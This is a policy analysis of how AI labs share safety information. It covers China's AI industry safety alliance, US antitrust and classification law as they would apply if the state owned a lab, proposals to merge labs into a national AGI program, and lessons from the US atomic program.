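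*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) treats DeepSeek's absence from this second round as significant. A reader commented under the article that there had been no second round to join, because the new version was a plan for future work that companies had not yet been asked to sign. The reader is probably right. The research institutions launched the revised text themselves, so a company's absence is little evidence of its attitude to safety.

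### What the companies disclosed and did

In July 2025, 18 companies described on the Alliance's website how they were meeting the commitments, including how they structure their safety teams, set risk limits, test their models by attacking them and respond to emergencies. CAICT counted 43 practices, an average of fewer than three per company across six commitments, although it may have counted only the best examples. By January 2026, the number of signatories had risen to 22.

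Nobody seems to have checked whether the disclosures were true. CAICT wrote that the industry could in future use testing, supervised trials and outside partners to make sure what companies disclosed was accurate and worked in practice. CAICT could do some of this itself, since it already evaluates models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT invited Chinese companies to register for a new round of tests in 2026, though a company that expected to do badly could presumably stay away.

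Evidence that Chinese AI companies are acting on safety was stronger in 2026 than in 2025. In October 2025, Elmgren and colleagues found that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, but also that compliance was patchy everywhere. In autumn 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 in stages, ByteDance had a new safety department, and the makers of Kimi had curbed its use for cyberattacks.

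These steps are hard to attribute to the Alliance. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, was not among the first 17 signatories. ByteDance's subsidiary had promised a specialized safety team almost two years before the new department appeared, so either the first team was inadequate or the company was building on it. Chinese companies also have other reasons to act, since they must complete a safety assessment and register with the authorities before offering a generative AI service to the public. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) found in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that Chinese labs mostly treat safety as a compliance obligation, and that regulators concentrate on controlling content.

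### The Alliance and the Forum compared

The Alliance does some of what the Forum does, but CAICT does much of the work that the Forum's members do together:

| Function | Frontier Model Forum | China's Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing practice | Members' experts meet in working groups and write joint reports | Companies post examples on a public website, and CAICT drafts standards |
| Sharing confidential warnings | Six members may warn each other under a signed agreement | CAICT collects reports of vulnerabilities; it knew of no industry-wide channel in January 2026 |
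| Paying for outside research | The AI Safety Fund gives grants | The commitments leave research to each company |
| Publishing methods | Reports and a rating scale for jailbreaks | Benchmarks, standards and reports, mostly from CAICT |
| Giving governments a joint contact | The Forum testifies and sends comments | A ministry's institute is the secretariat |

The Alliance is strongest at publishing methods. More than 30 organizations helped CAICT build its safety benchmark, which has over a million test items and uses more than 20 kinds of attack. The Forum has published nothing on that scale. A public institute can keep doing this work for years, and companies of every size can use the result.

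The alliance is weakest at sharing confidential warnings. In its January 2026 report, CAICT admitted that the industry had no mechanism for sharing information about risks. Data on vulnerabilities, lessons from incidents and defenses against attacks were scattered among companies, and most firms that ran into a problem could not learn from others that had already solved it. Companies also had not agreed on how to report, assess and repair flaws. CAICT cited the Forum's members as an example of firms that share such information.

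CAICT has built a database of AI vulnerabilities that takes reports from security companies and independent researchers. It has had some practical use. Concordia AI describes a 2026 case in which CAICT and several universities disclosed a vulnerability in AI agents and had it patched. But the reports go to a government institute, which decides what to do with them, whereas the Forum's agreement leaves governments out.

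Chinese companies may warn each other privately without outsiders knowing, but the public evidence suggests that the Alliance's members mainly receive standards, tests and requests for disclosure from CAICT. The commitments carry no penalties, so members are not obliged to comply with these requests. Regulators issue binding instructions under separate rules.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

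CnAISDA represents China abroad, which the Alliance is not well placed to do. It launched in February 2025 alongside an AI summit in Paris. According to a second paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it calls itself China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Its Chinese name means "network", which is more accurate than the "association" in its English name. Its members are existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the state-backed Beijing Academy of AI and Shanghai AI Lab, and CAICT. The companies that signed the Alliance's commitments are not members in their own right.

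Elmgren and colleagues found that in October 2025 it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. But its main public spokesperson was Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and its leaders included Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award for computer science. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* noted in April 2025 that the organization claimed government backing, though no official had publicly endorsed it. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, later confirmed the backing.

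Its contacts abroad have mostly taken place at conferences. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known scientists to warn about AI, joined Chinese officials and researchers at its meeting in Shanghai in July 2025. Its founding document proposes early warning thresholds for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, and cooperation among the world's safety institutes. US policy has made contact harder. In March 2025 the US put the Beijing Academy of AI on its Entity List, which restricts trade with organizations it considers a security risk. The listing does not prohibit conversation, but it gives American researchers a reason to be cautious.

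By 2026 the Chinese government was also using other channels. China and the US opened an official dialogue on AI in May. In July, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier, had been established in Shanghai. CnAISDA may become less important as governments talk directly, although scientists can often discuss technical problems more freely than diplomats.

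Neither CnAISDA nor the Alliance gives American companies a confidential way to warn Chinese ones. If a Forum member found a jailbreak that also worked on DeepSeek's models, it would have to contact DeepSeek directly or go through the U.S. or Chinese government.

### State-owned developers elsewhere

State-owned developers can sign the same promises as private labs, as the Seoul commitments show. The Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models and belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, was one of the 16 original signatories, along with all six of the Forum's current members. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* reports that Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, pointed to the presence of companies from China and the United Arab Emirates.

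A government gives up little when a developer it controls signs the safety commitments. Each signatory publishes its own plan for managing risk and never has to show a rival anything confidential, so the signatories do not need to trust each other. Joining the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement would require much more trust, and no state-owned developer has joined.

### Partner or arm of the ministry?

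One can read the Alliance as proof that an industry safety body can function with state members. State-owned China Mobile and privately owned Alibaba signed the same text, and there is no sign that private companies left because state-owned ones joined. State direction did not prevent members from exchanging published practices, and government money probably helped pay for the benchmark. The ministry's institute has also been candid about the industry's weaknesses, including its own failure to build a channel for warnings.

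The Alliance can also be read as an arm of the ministry, with companies signing because it would be unwise to refuse. Elmgren and colleagues call it "a part of CAICT", and the changes in the 2025 text support that description. Companies launched the first commitments, and state institutions rewrote them seven months later. A signature obtained this way is weak evidence of what a company believes, although signing may still lead the company to create a safety team that would not otherwise exist.

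The second reading fits the evidence better because the ministry's institute runs the Alliance's secretariat, drafts the commitments, tests the models and receives the reports. The presence of state-owned members is not the reason, since they have no more formal power in the Alliance than the private ones. WANO has state-owned members too, but it sends its reviews to the operators rather than to a ministry.

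A US government that controlled some of the Forum's members might find the Chinese arrangement convenient. It could move the Forum's secretariat into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the working groups and published methods would probably continue. The confidential warnings would be less likely to continue, because they would go to the office that tests the labs' next models.

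## The law on sharing safety information when members belong to the state

Antitrust law is the main legal limit on what the Frontier Model Forum's members can tell each other, because all six are competing private companies. If the US government owned one of them, that limit would loosen, at least for the lab it owned. Rules on classified information, officials' conflicts of interest, open meetings and public records would then apply, and the classification rules could restrict safety warnings much more than antitrust law does.

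### Why rivals are careful

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

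A warning about a jailbreak should pass this test easily, because it helps other companies fix their products and reveals nothing about prices. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed exchanges of technical data on cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that the 2014 statement does not necessarily cover coordination over models' capabilities or release dates. Some warnings contain this information. If a lab told its rivals that the model it planned to release in March could help someone design a virus, it would be disclosing both a capability and a release date.

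Even a company with a good defense may withhold safety information to avoid being sued. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue when federal officials choose not to. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that this fear deters useful cooperation. He notes that when OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, they used only models already released, possibly because of antitrust worries. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that the two were negotiating a binding agreement to stress-test each other's models, again only those already on sale. Outside testing could do more good before a model is released.

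The Forum's information-sharing agreement avoids most of this risk, partly because it does not commit members to act together on a warning, for example by all delaying models that fail the same test.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some antitrust protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason to qualifying ventures, and partners who notify the government owe only actual damages if they lose a suit. The act excludes agreements that restrict output. Companies could also consult general guidelines on working with competitors until December 2024, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department withdrew them as outdated. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal. The two agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidance in February 2026, according to ProMarket.

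### Amodei's request for a waiver

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the leading labs to improve their models more slowly. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that he wanted labs in democratic countries to agree on checkpoints, under which a model that showed a certain dangerous ability would have to pass set safety tests before its developer could continue. He acknowledged that some of this would need government mediation or antitrust waivers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

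The conversations are much easier to defend than the checkpoints, because an agreement to hold back products looks like an agreement to limit output. A safety motive may not make such an agreement lawful. In 1978 a professional association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks, but that a company's lawyers would have good reason not to rely on that.

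FTC chair Ferguson objected to calls for AI antitrust exemptions at a Georgetown University event on September 15. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. When companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, he said, "all of my alarm bells go off". He thought they were seeking barriers against new competitors.

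A strong objection to a broad exemption is that it would let large companies coordinate while small ones struggled with the costs of complying with regulation, which can be high. The objection is weaker for warnings about jailbreaks, since a company gains no market power by helping its rivals patch their models. It still has some force there, because labs outside the Forum do not receive the warnings.

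OpenAI did not think a waiver was necessary for safety talks. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any lab with a concern. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found that most of the antitrust experts it consulted opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a specific plan. The department issued such letters quickly to medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic.

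Neither guidance nor a letter would bind private plaintiffs. On September 18, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (SpaceXAI in the complaint), alleging that their leaders' public support for Amodei's essay amounted to an illegal agreement. The subscribers will have to prove that an agreement existed, and praise for an essay is weak evidence of that. They could have sued even if Ferguson had been enthusiastic about the proposal.

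Informal White House approval would not protect the companies either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies had bought up surplus gasoline to support its price, and argued that federal officials knew and approved. The Supreme Court ruled that officials who had "winked at" the scheme could not give the companies immunity. Signatories of the White House Accord can probably meet and set safety standards lawfully, but they would be taking a risk if they also discussed release dates, because the Accord does not give them immunity.

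### When the government owns a member

In *Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004), a maker of mail sacks accused the Postal Service of trying to create a monopoly in them. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the antitrust laws did not apply because the Postal Service is part of the federal government, which is not a "person" that can violate the Sherman Act. A lab that Congress turned into a government agency would probably have the same protection.

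A lab might not have that protection if the government simply bought its shares. The Sherman Act defines "person" to include corporations, and the Court said it would have had to consider that definition if Congress had made the Postal Service a corporation, but it did not say how it would have ruled. Congress can also remove the protection, as it did in 2006 for the Postal Service's products that compete with those of private carriers. Private labs would probably demand that Congress do the same to a state-owned lab that started selling chatbots to their customers.

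Any exemption would cover only the state entity. If one of the Forum's six members were exempt, the other five would still have to obey Section 1 when exchanging information with each other.

Antitrust law might treat information sharing between labs differently if the government owned several of them. In *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, because they have the same interests. A government that owned all of OpenAI and all of Anthropic could argue that the same rule applies to the two labs.

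If the state let its labs compete, they would have a weaker argument that they were a single business under antitrust law. In *American Needle v. National Football League* (2010), the league's 32 teams had licensed their logos jointly and given one company exclusive rights to make caps. The league claimed to be a single business, but the Supreme Court disagreed because each team made its own decisions and had its own interests. Labs with separate managers and profit targets would resemble the teams in that respect, although unlike the teams they would have the same owner.

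A minority shareholding would change very little. A lab in which the government held 5 percent would still be a private company, and antitrust law would still treat two such labs as separate companies. Lower courts have disagreed about how far below full ownership *Copperweld* applies, but 5 percent is far below the disputed range. If the government held shares in several labs, as Altman has suggested, it would also have to be careful about board seats, because the Clayton Act generally prohibits the same person from serving as a director of two competing corporations.

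Compulsory orders would give the labs more legal protection than a small state shareholding. Felstead notes that if a law required developers to stop work when a model crossed a danger threshold, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because companies that obey the law are not conspiring. The Defense Production Act also protects companies from damages for complying with orders made under it. The labs might therefore face lawsuits if they paused together at a White House official's request, but not if an official with the legal power to do so ordered the pause.

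### Secrets, shareholdings and public records

Under President Obama's 2009 order on classification, the government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. That normally excludes what a private lab discovers about its own model at its own expense, but it would include a state-owned lab's discoveries, so an official could classify a jailbreak on the day the lab found it. Only people with a security clearance and a need to know could then hear about it. A private company needs clearances for itself and its staff before it can keep classified documents, and foreign citizens, who do important work at American labs, generally cannot get one.

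The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicts a similar problem for a body that tests models before release. The body would soon produce findings that were national security secrets, and its access to every lab would make it a prime target for spies. The report also warns that overly cautious officials could leave dangerous capabilities unexamined. The 2009 order prohibits classifying information to hide mistakes, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition, but a private lab could hardly challenge a classification decision it had not been told about.

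Conflict-of-interest law would affect individual employees. The Lever Act's 1917 rule concerned contracts, but the current criminal law covers almost any specific government matter that could affect the finances of an official or the official's spouse, minor child or outside employer. AI researchers often hold valuable shares in companies they have worked for. Regulations exempt small holdings in publicly traded companies, but someone who moved from Google to a state-owned lab and kept a large holding might need a waiver before helping to decide whether to warn Google about a flaw.

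Justice Department lawyers concluded in 1996 that this law generally kept officials from joining the boards of private nonprofits as part of their official duties, because they would owe loyalty to two organizations. The Office of Government Ethics created an exemption in 2013, so a federal employee could now represent a state-owned lab on the Forum's operating board. But staff of state-owned companies are not always federal employees. Amtrak's are not, for example, although the Tennessee Valley Authority's are.

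Open-meeting rules would matter if the government ran the Forum. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies to groups that agencies set up or use to get collective advice. These groups must announce their meetings, let the public attend and have a balanced membership, although agencies can close sessions that would reveal classified information or trade secrets. In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the act did not cover an American Bar Association committee that rated possible judges, because a private group had formed it. The Forum is in much the same position now, but the act would probably cover it if an agency took over the secretariat.

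Agencies can sometimes get around the act. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security used a legal exemption to set up a council where companies and officials could discuss threats to infrastructure in private. The department abolished the council in March 2025.

The Freedom of Information Act covers "Government controlled corporations" as well as ordinary agencies, so a journalist might ask a state-owned lab for the warnings it had received. The lab could withhold classified information, trade secrets and confidential commercial information, which would cover most warnings. It would still have to search its files and, if the journalist sued, defend the refusal in court.

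A company can come under government control without all its records becoming public. A federal agency took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, and the campaign group Judicial Watch asked the agency for records of the companies' political donations. An appeals court rejected the request in 2011 because nobody at the agency had read the records or relied on them. On that reasoning, a warning that stayed in a state-controlled lab's files would be better protected from disclosure than one an official had used to make a decision.

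### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act provides a lawful way for competitors to cooperate under government supervision. It works in six steps:

1. The government finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense. The act defines this broadly enough to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.
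2. The agency in charge gets the attorney general's approval to consult companies. The attorney general must first consult the chairman of the FTC.
3. The agency announces meetings at which the companies draft an agreement. A federal official chairs them, and the agency keeps a full transcript.
4. The agency certifies that the agreement is necessary. The attorney general must also find that nothing less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the same purpose.
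5. Companies join and carry out the agreement, often through more detailed plans of action, while antitrust officials monitor them.
6. The agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it.

A company that follows the agreement gets a defense against federal and state antitrust suits, but it has to prove that it complied. It loses the defense if the other side shows that it acted in order to break antitrust law.

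The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used this procedure during the pandemic to let manufacturers and distributors coordinate supplies of medical goods such as masks. It held a public meeting on a draft agreement in May 2020, and the agreement took effect on August 17. The first plan of action under the agreement, for protective equipment, followed in December, about nine months after President Trump declared a national emergency. A company that has just found a dangerous flaw can't wait that long, so the government would need an agreement in place beforehand.

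The procedure could cover AI models that help attackers make biological weapons or break into infrastructure, and any activity under an approved agreement is exempt from the advisory committee act. The fourth step is the difficult one. If Justice Department officials maintain that labs can already share warnings lawfully, the attorney general can hardly find that they need a special agreement to do it. A joint pause would meet the test more easily, since it is probably illegal without an agreement. But the attorney general would have to consult Ferguson, who objects to that kind of exemption and who, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), is also a vice-chair of the White House task force on AI.

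A section 708 agreement would also put federal officials in charge of the meetings and give antitrust enforcers access to the records. The Forum's members chose to keep governments out of their own agreement, and some would probably share less under a federal one. A state-owned lab would have less reason to withhold information, because the government could read its files anyway.

Most of the Defense Production Act, including the power to give companies compulsory orders, expires unless Congress renews it, and recent extensions have been short. Section 708 has no expiry date, so the government could still make voluntary agreements if the other powers lapsed.

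### The 2015 cybersecurity law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 would be a better fit for most warnings, because sharing under it needs no prior approval. It lets private companies exchange information about cyber threats and defenses without violating antitrust law. Information they give the federal government is exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and regulators may not use it to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities. The limit on enforcement addresses the fear that a warning to a state-owned lab would end up with a regulator.

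The law was written for attacks on computer systems, so it may not cover a prompt that makes a model give instructions for a biological weapon. Felstead recommends that Congress add AI explicitly or pass a separate exemption. The law is also temporary. Congress let it lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and an extension early in 2026 ran only until September 30. Any company relying on it in December 2026 would need to confirm that Congress had extended it again.

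### A flaw found by a state-owned lab

Suppose that the government owned OpenAI but ran it as a separate company, and that Anthropic was still private. OpenAI's testers find a prompt that removes the safeguards from their own model and from Anthropic's. The main question is whether the government classifies it:

| Who wants to warn whom | If the flaw is unclassified | If the flaw is classified |
|---|---|---|
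| OpenAI warns Anthropic | It can, under the Forum's agreement, if its owner allows it | It can tell only cleared staff with a need to know |
| Anthropic passes the warning to Google | It can, if the agreement's terms allow it | It cannot, without the government's permission |
| Anthropic finds the same flaw itself and warns Google | It can, under the Forum's agreement | It normally can, because the discovery is its own |

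Antitrust law would hardly matter in any of these cases. A description of only the flaw contains no prices or release dates, so it fits the 2014 statement even if the 2015 law has lapsed. An OpenAI employee who owns a lot of Anthropic stock might have to leave the decision to a colleague.

If the flaw were classified, Anthropic's cleared staff might be unable to explain it to the engineers who had to fix it. The sensible solution would be for officials to release an unclassified description with just enough detail for a patch. They might not want to, because an intelligence agency could use the same flaw against foreign users of Anthropic's model.

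The government already has a procedure for this kind of dilemma. Under a policy it published in 2017, a board of agencies weighs the benefit of telling a product's maker about a flaw against the value of keeping the flaw secret for use in spying or law enforcement. The policy favors disclosure in most cases. It clearly covers a bug in software that both labs use, but it may not cover a jailbreak, because it excludes some cases in which people misuse a product's ordinary features.

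If Anthropic found the flaw first, it would be free to warn OpenAI but might hesitate, since the warning could reach a regulator. It could ask OpenAI to promise confidentiality, which would help protect the warning from a freedom-of-information request but might not stop OpenAI's owner from reading it. Because sharing is voluntary, Anthropic could also lawfully warn Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta without telling OpenAI.

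## Whether a merged national program leaves work for an industry safety body

If the government merged OpenAI and Anthropic instead of owning them separately, warnings between them would become internal messages, and antitrust law and the Forum's information-sharing agreement would hardly matter. Much of the Forum's other work would also become ordinary management. But a merged program would have difficulty checking its own work, and many AI developers outside it would still have reason to cooperate on safety.

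### Proposals to combine the labs

Leopold Aschenbrenner described the best-known version of a merged national program in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2028 at the latest, the US government would be running a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. He expected the leading labs to merge "voluntarily", a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, and Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power.

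He does not think this requires government ownership. The labs and the big cloud companies could form a joint venture that worked for the Defense Department much as Boeing does. The researchers might still have different employers, but they would work on one model under one set of orders.

On safety, Aschenbrenner argues that competing startups will race each other. American labs may need to give up part of their lead over China to solve a safety problem, which they can only do if they all agree. He wants a single chain of command to make that decision for them. He doesn't mention the Forum or any other industry safety body.

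Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers what a merged project would need, without taking a position on whether the labs should merge. Her main proposal is a board of technical experts with legal power from Congress to stop the project from training a larger model or deploying a new one. One team would audit the project's safety work, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage. Any technician could halt a training run, though longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people.

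*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organization Forethought, concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate too much power, but stresses that this is very uncertain. It also points out that rivalry has some safety benefits, because competing labs have reasons to look for flaws in each other's systems, publish safety research so they look responsible, and make safer products if customers can tell the difference.

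Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) considers a merger across several countries, modeled on the organization that built the first global network of communications satellites in the 1960s. The US started with about 60 percent of the votes, but 14 kinds of important decision also needed support from members holding another 12.5 percent. Private companies built the satellites under competitive contracts, and members had free access to all the inventions and technical data. In an AI project organized this way, members would share safety data without having to negotiate it separately. But US export rules on military technology made it hard for Intelsat to get information from military satellite programs, and AI has more military uses than satellites did.

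A later note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), proposes that the project hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop its models. Member countries would ban larger training runs elsewhere unless the project approved them. Changing the project's safety policy would take two-thirds of the votes, and the US would have 52 percent, so it could not loosen the policy alone. Companies could buy shares but not vote. The Forum's members now write their own safety policies, so they would lose a lot of influence.

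The research group Convergence Analysis thinks a full merger is unlikely. Its *Soft Nationalization* (2024) argues that officials would worry about slowing innovation, that the parent companies are too large to buy, and that the government could get most of what it wanted through rules and contracts. It lists 13 sets of measures, from safety reporting to a "Unified National AI Agency" that would absorb the labs' main programs. One reader objected that these obstacles would matter little to a government that was really frightened of superintelligence. That seems right, but as the group replied, such a government might still choose control without ownership.

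Most of the measures would leave the Forum's members as separate companies. One measure, mandatory sharing of research findings with a federal agency, would affect the Forum directly. The agency would receive each lab's findings, but the labs would not necessarily learn anything from each other.

### The Genesis Mission

The closest thing to a national AI program in December 2026 is the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific research. The White House's executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, but the mission does not merge any labs. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 science projects in the mission's first year, and companies contribute to them from outside.

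In October 2026, eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing. According to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*, OpenAI promised $200 million, Anthropic and Google $150 million each, and Amazon's cloud business $50 million. These four Forum members pledged a total of $550 million, mostly in services rather than cash, compared with the Forum's 2025 revenue of about $3 million.

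FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. But the Genesis Mission's consortium grew from about 40 organizations in July to about 70 by November. If the government ever wanted to bring the labs together, many of them would already belong to the consortium. Its purpose is science, however, and nothing public suggests that its members use it to exchange safety warnings.

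### The five functions under one employer

Suppose the government went further and merged all six members' labs. The table shows what would happen to each of the Forum's functions.

| Function | What the merged program could do itself | What would still need someone outside |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing practice | Choose one set of rules | Judging whether the rules are good |
| Sharing confidential warnings | Order staff to report flaws | Warning developers who are not in the program |
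| Paying for outside research | Fund it from its own budget | Choosing researchers who do not depend on the program |
| Publishing methods | Circulate them internally | Giving other companies methods they can use |
| Giving governments a joint contact | Nothing, since the government runs it | Telling Congress and allies what is happening |

A merger would most affect the body's work of comparing labs' practices. According to Hastings-Woodhouse in 2025, OpenAI's policy was to test for dangerous capabilities each time a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) doubled. Anthropic tested at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold one. If effective compute grew a hundredfold, OpenAI's rule would require six rounds of tests, Anthropic's three and Google's two. A merged program could adopt OpenAI's rule. But if a dangerous ability appeared between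 two tests, no other lab would be testing on a different schedule that might catch it.

The former rivals should find it easier to share warnings in a merged program. The Forum's agreement lets a company keep quiet about an embarrassing flaw, whereas an employer can order its staff to report one. Someone must still read the report and act on it. Britain's Coal Board left a memorandum on sliding tips in a drawer for years before the Aberfan disaster. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying the system that US intelligence agencies set up in 1959 for urgent threats. In its first year, that system cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

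Unlike a rival company, employees also have a boss who can punish them for speaking up. She therefore recommends a formal process for disagreeing, modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's. A panel of three experts, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the complaint, and someone else can present it to keep the employee anonymous.

A government program could easily afford more outside research than the Forum's AI Safety Fund has paid for. But researchers who depended on the program for money, and probably for access to its models, would be reluctant to embarrass it. When Britain nationalized coal, Parliament gave safety research to the ministry rather than to the Coal Board. A similar arrangement could work for AI without involving an industry body.

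A merged program could manage with an internal scale for rating jailbreaks and would have little commercial reason to publish it. Other companies would still need a public scale, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could maintain it.

The joint contact would lose its original purpose, because officials would no longer need to ask an association what six companies were doing once the companies' labs reported to them. But Congress might find it harder to get an honest answer. The Defense Department's inspector general already reports to Congress twice a year, and the reports are made public except for secret material. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector for an AI project because ordinary auditors would lack the technical knowledge.

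### Does a merger end the need for the Forum?

The best argument that a merged program could replace an industry safety body is about competition. The Forum cannot stop its members from racing, and any agreement between them to slow down could break antitrust law. In 2025 Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a less careful company was overtaking it. A merged program could set a single threshold for pausing, with no domestic rival to ignore it. It would also have every former lab's incident records, not just those the companies chose to share.

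A merger would not remove all the pressure to hurry. Forethought notes that teams inside a single project could still race each other, and that the government might be less willing to pause if it had merged the labs to beat China. The program's one advantage would be that its leaders could lawfully order a pause at any time, though it is much less certain that they would want to.

In a merged program, everyone who compared the former labs' methods would work for the same organization. If its leaders believed a test was good enough, researchers might find it hard to show otherwise, and no competitor would have an incentive to try. Forethought similarly argues that fewer people outside the program would have the expertise to notice misconduct.

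Secrecy would make this worse. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which calls for more government involvement in securing the labs, claims that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated all of them. A program based on this belief would probably keep most outsiders away from its models. Hastings-Woodhouse wants to recruit board members from organizations such as METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks independently of the labs. METR gained some of its expertise by testing models for OpenAI and Anthropic. If it lost that access, its experts would gradually become less able to judge the newest systems.

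A merger would remove the obstacles that made the Forum's agreement necessary, but the program would still need independent scrutiny. A board, an inspector or a second laboratory could provide it instead of an industry body if the government gave it enough independence, and the US atomic program tried all three.

### The atomic program's outsiders

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government a monopoly on nuclear materials and the reactors that made them. A civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the Manhattan Project's plants and laboratories at the start of 1947. Contractors did most of the work. General Electric ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos.

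The contractors did not form an industry association for atomic work in the first years of the monopoly. They had only one customer, and the law made almost all information about reactors and weapons secret unless the Commission released it. In 1948 a group of industrialists advising the Commission complained that companies could not tell what they might contribute because they were not allowed to know what the program was doing.

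The Commission did want outside advice on accidents, and in 1947 it set up the Reactor Safeguard Committee, a small group of scientists led by the physicist Edward Teller. The committee worked out how much empty land a reactor should have around it. The radius in miles was one hundredth of the square root of the reactor's heat output in kilowatts, so a 50,000-kilowatt reactor needed about 2.2 miles, and a large modern power reactor, at about 3 million kilowatts, would need more than 17 miles.

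Some people in the program joked that the committee's job was to prevent reactors, but its worries about reactors near cities helped persuade the Commission to open a remote testing station in Idaho in 1949. General Electric agreed to enclose its planned reactor near Schenectady, New York, in a steel sphere 225 feet across. A few outsiders could evidently influence a state monopoly without help from an industry association.

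The Commission's safety advisers could not overrule it, however. In 1956 a successor committee told the Commission that it lacked enough information to be confident that a reactor planned near Detroit would be safe there. The Commission issued a construction permit anyway and did not publish the advice. Congress reacted in 1957 by making the committee permanent by law and requiring that its reports on such projects be public. The reactor partly melted in 1966 without injuring anyone.

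Secrecy also protected some much worse decisions. In December 1949 the Hanford plant deliberately released thousands of curies of radioactive iodine into the air in an experiment on detecting Soviet plutonium production. People living downwind did not find out until 1986.

The state monopoly on nuclear weapons ran for about four decades before Congress created an outside inspector for the weapons plants, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, in a defense law for the 1989 financial year. The board's five members must be experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three can belong to the same political party. The Energy Department must give the board access to the plants and answer its recommendations, but it doesn't have to follow them.

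### A second laboratory

The government opened a second weapons laboratory in 1952, at Livermore in California. Teller and the physicist Ernest Lawrence had campaigned for it, partly because Teller thought Los Alamos was too slow in developing the hydrogen bomb. The Commission's main scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, opposed a second lab because they thought it would divide scarce talent. Supporters of a merged AI program could object to keeping two labs for the same reason.

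Livermore's first two test explosions, in 1953, were far weaker than planned, and one left part of its test tower standing. The laboratory later became a serious competitor to Los Alamos, and designers at the two laboratories came to review each other's weapons. These reviews mattered more after the US stopped nuclear tests in 1992, because the laboratories could no longer settle disagreements with a test explosion.

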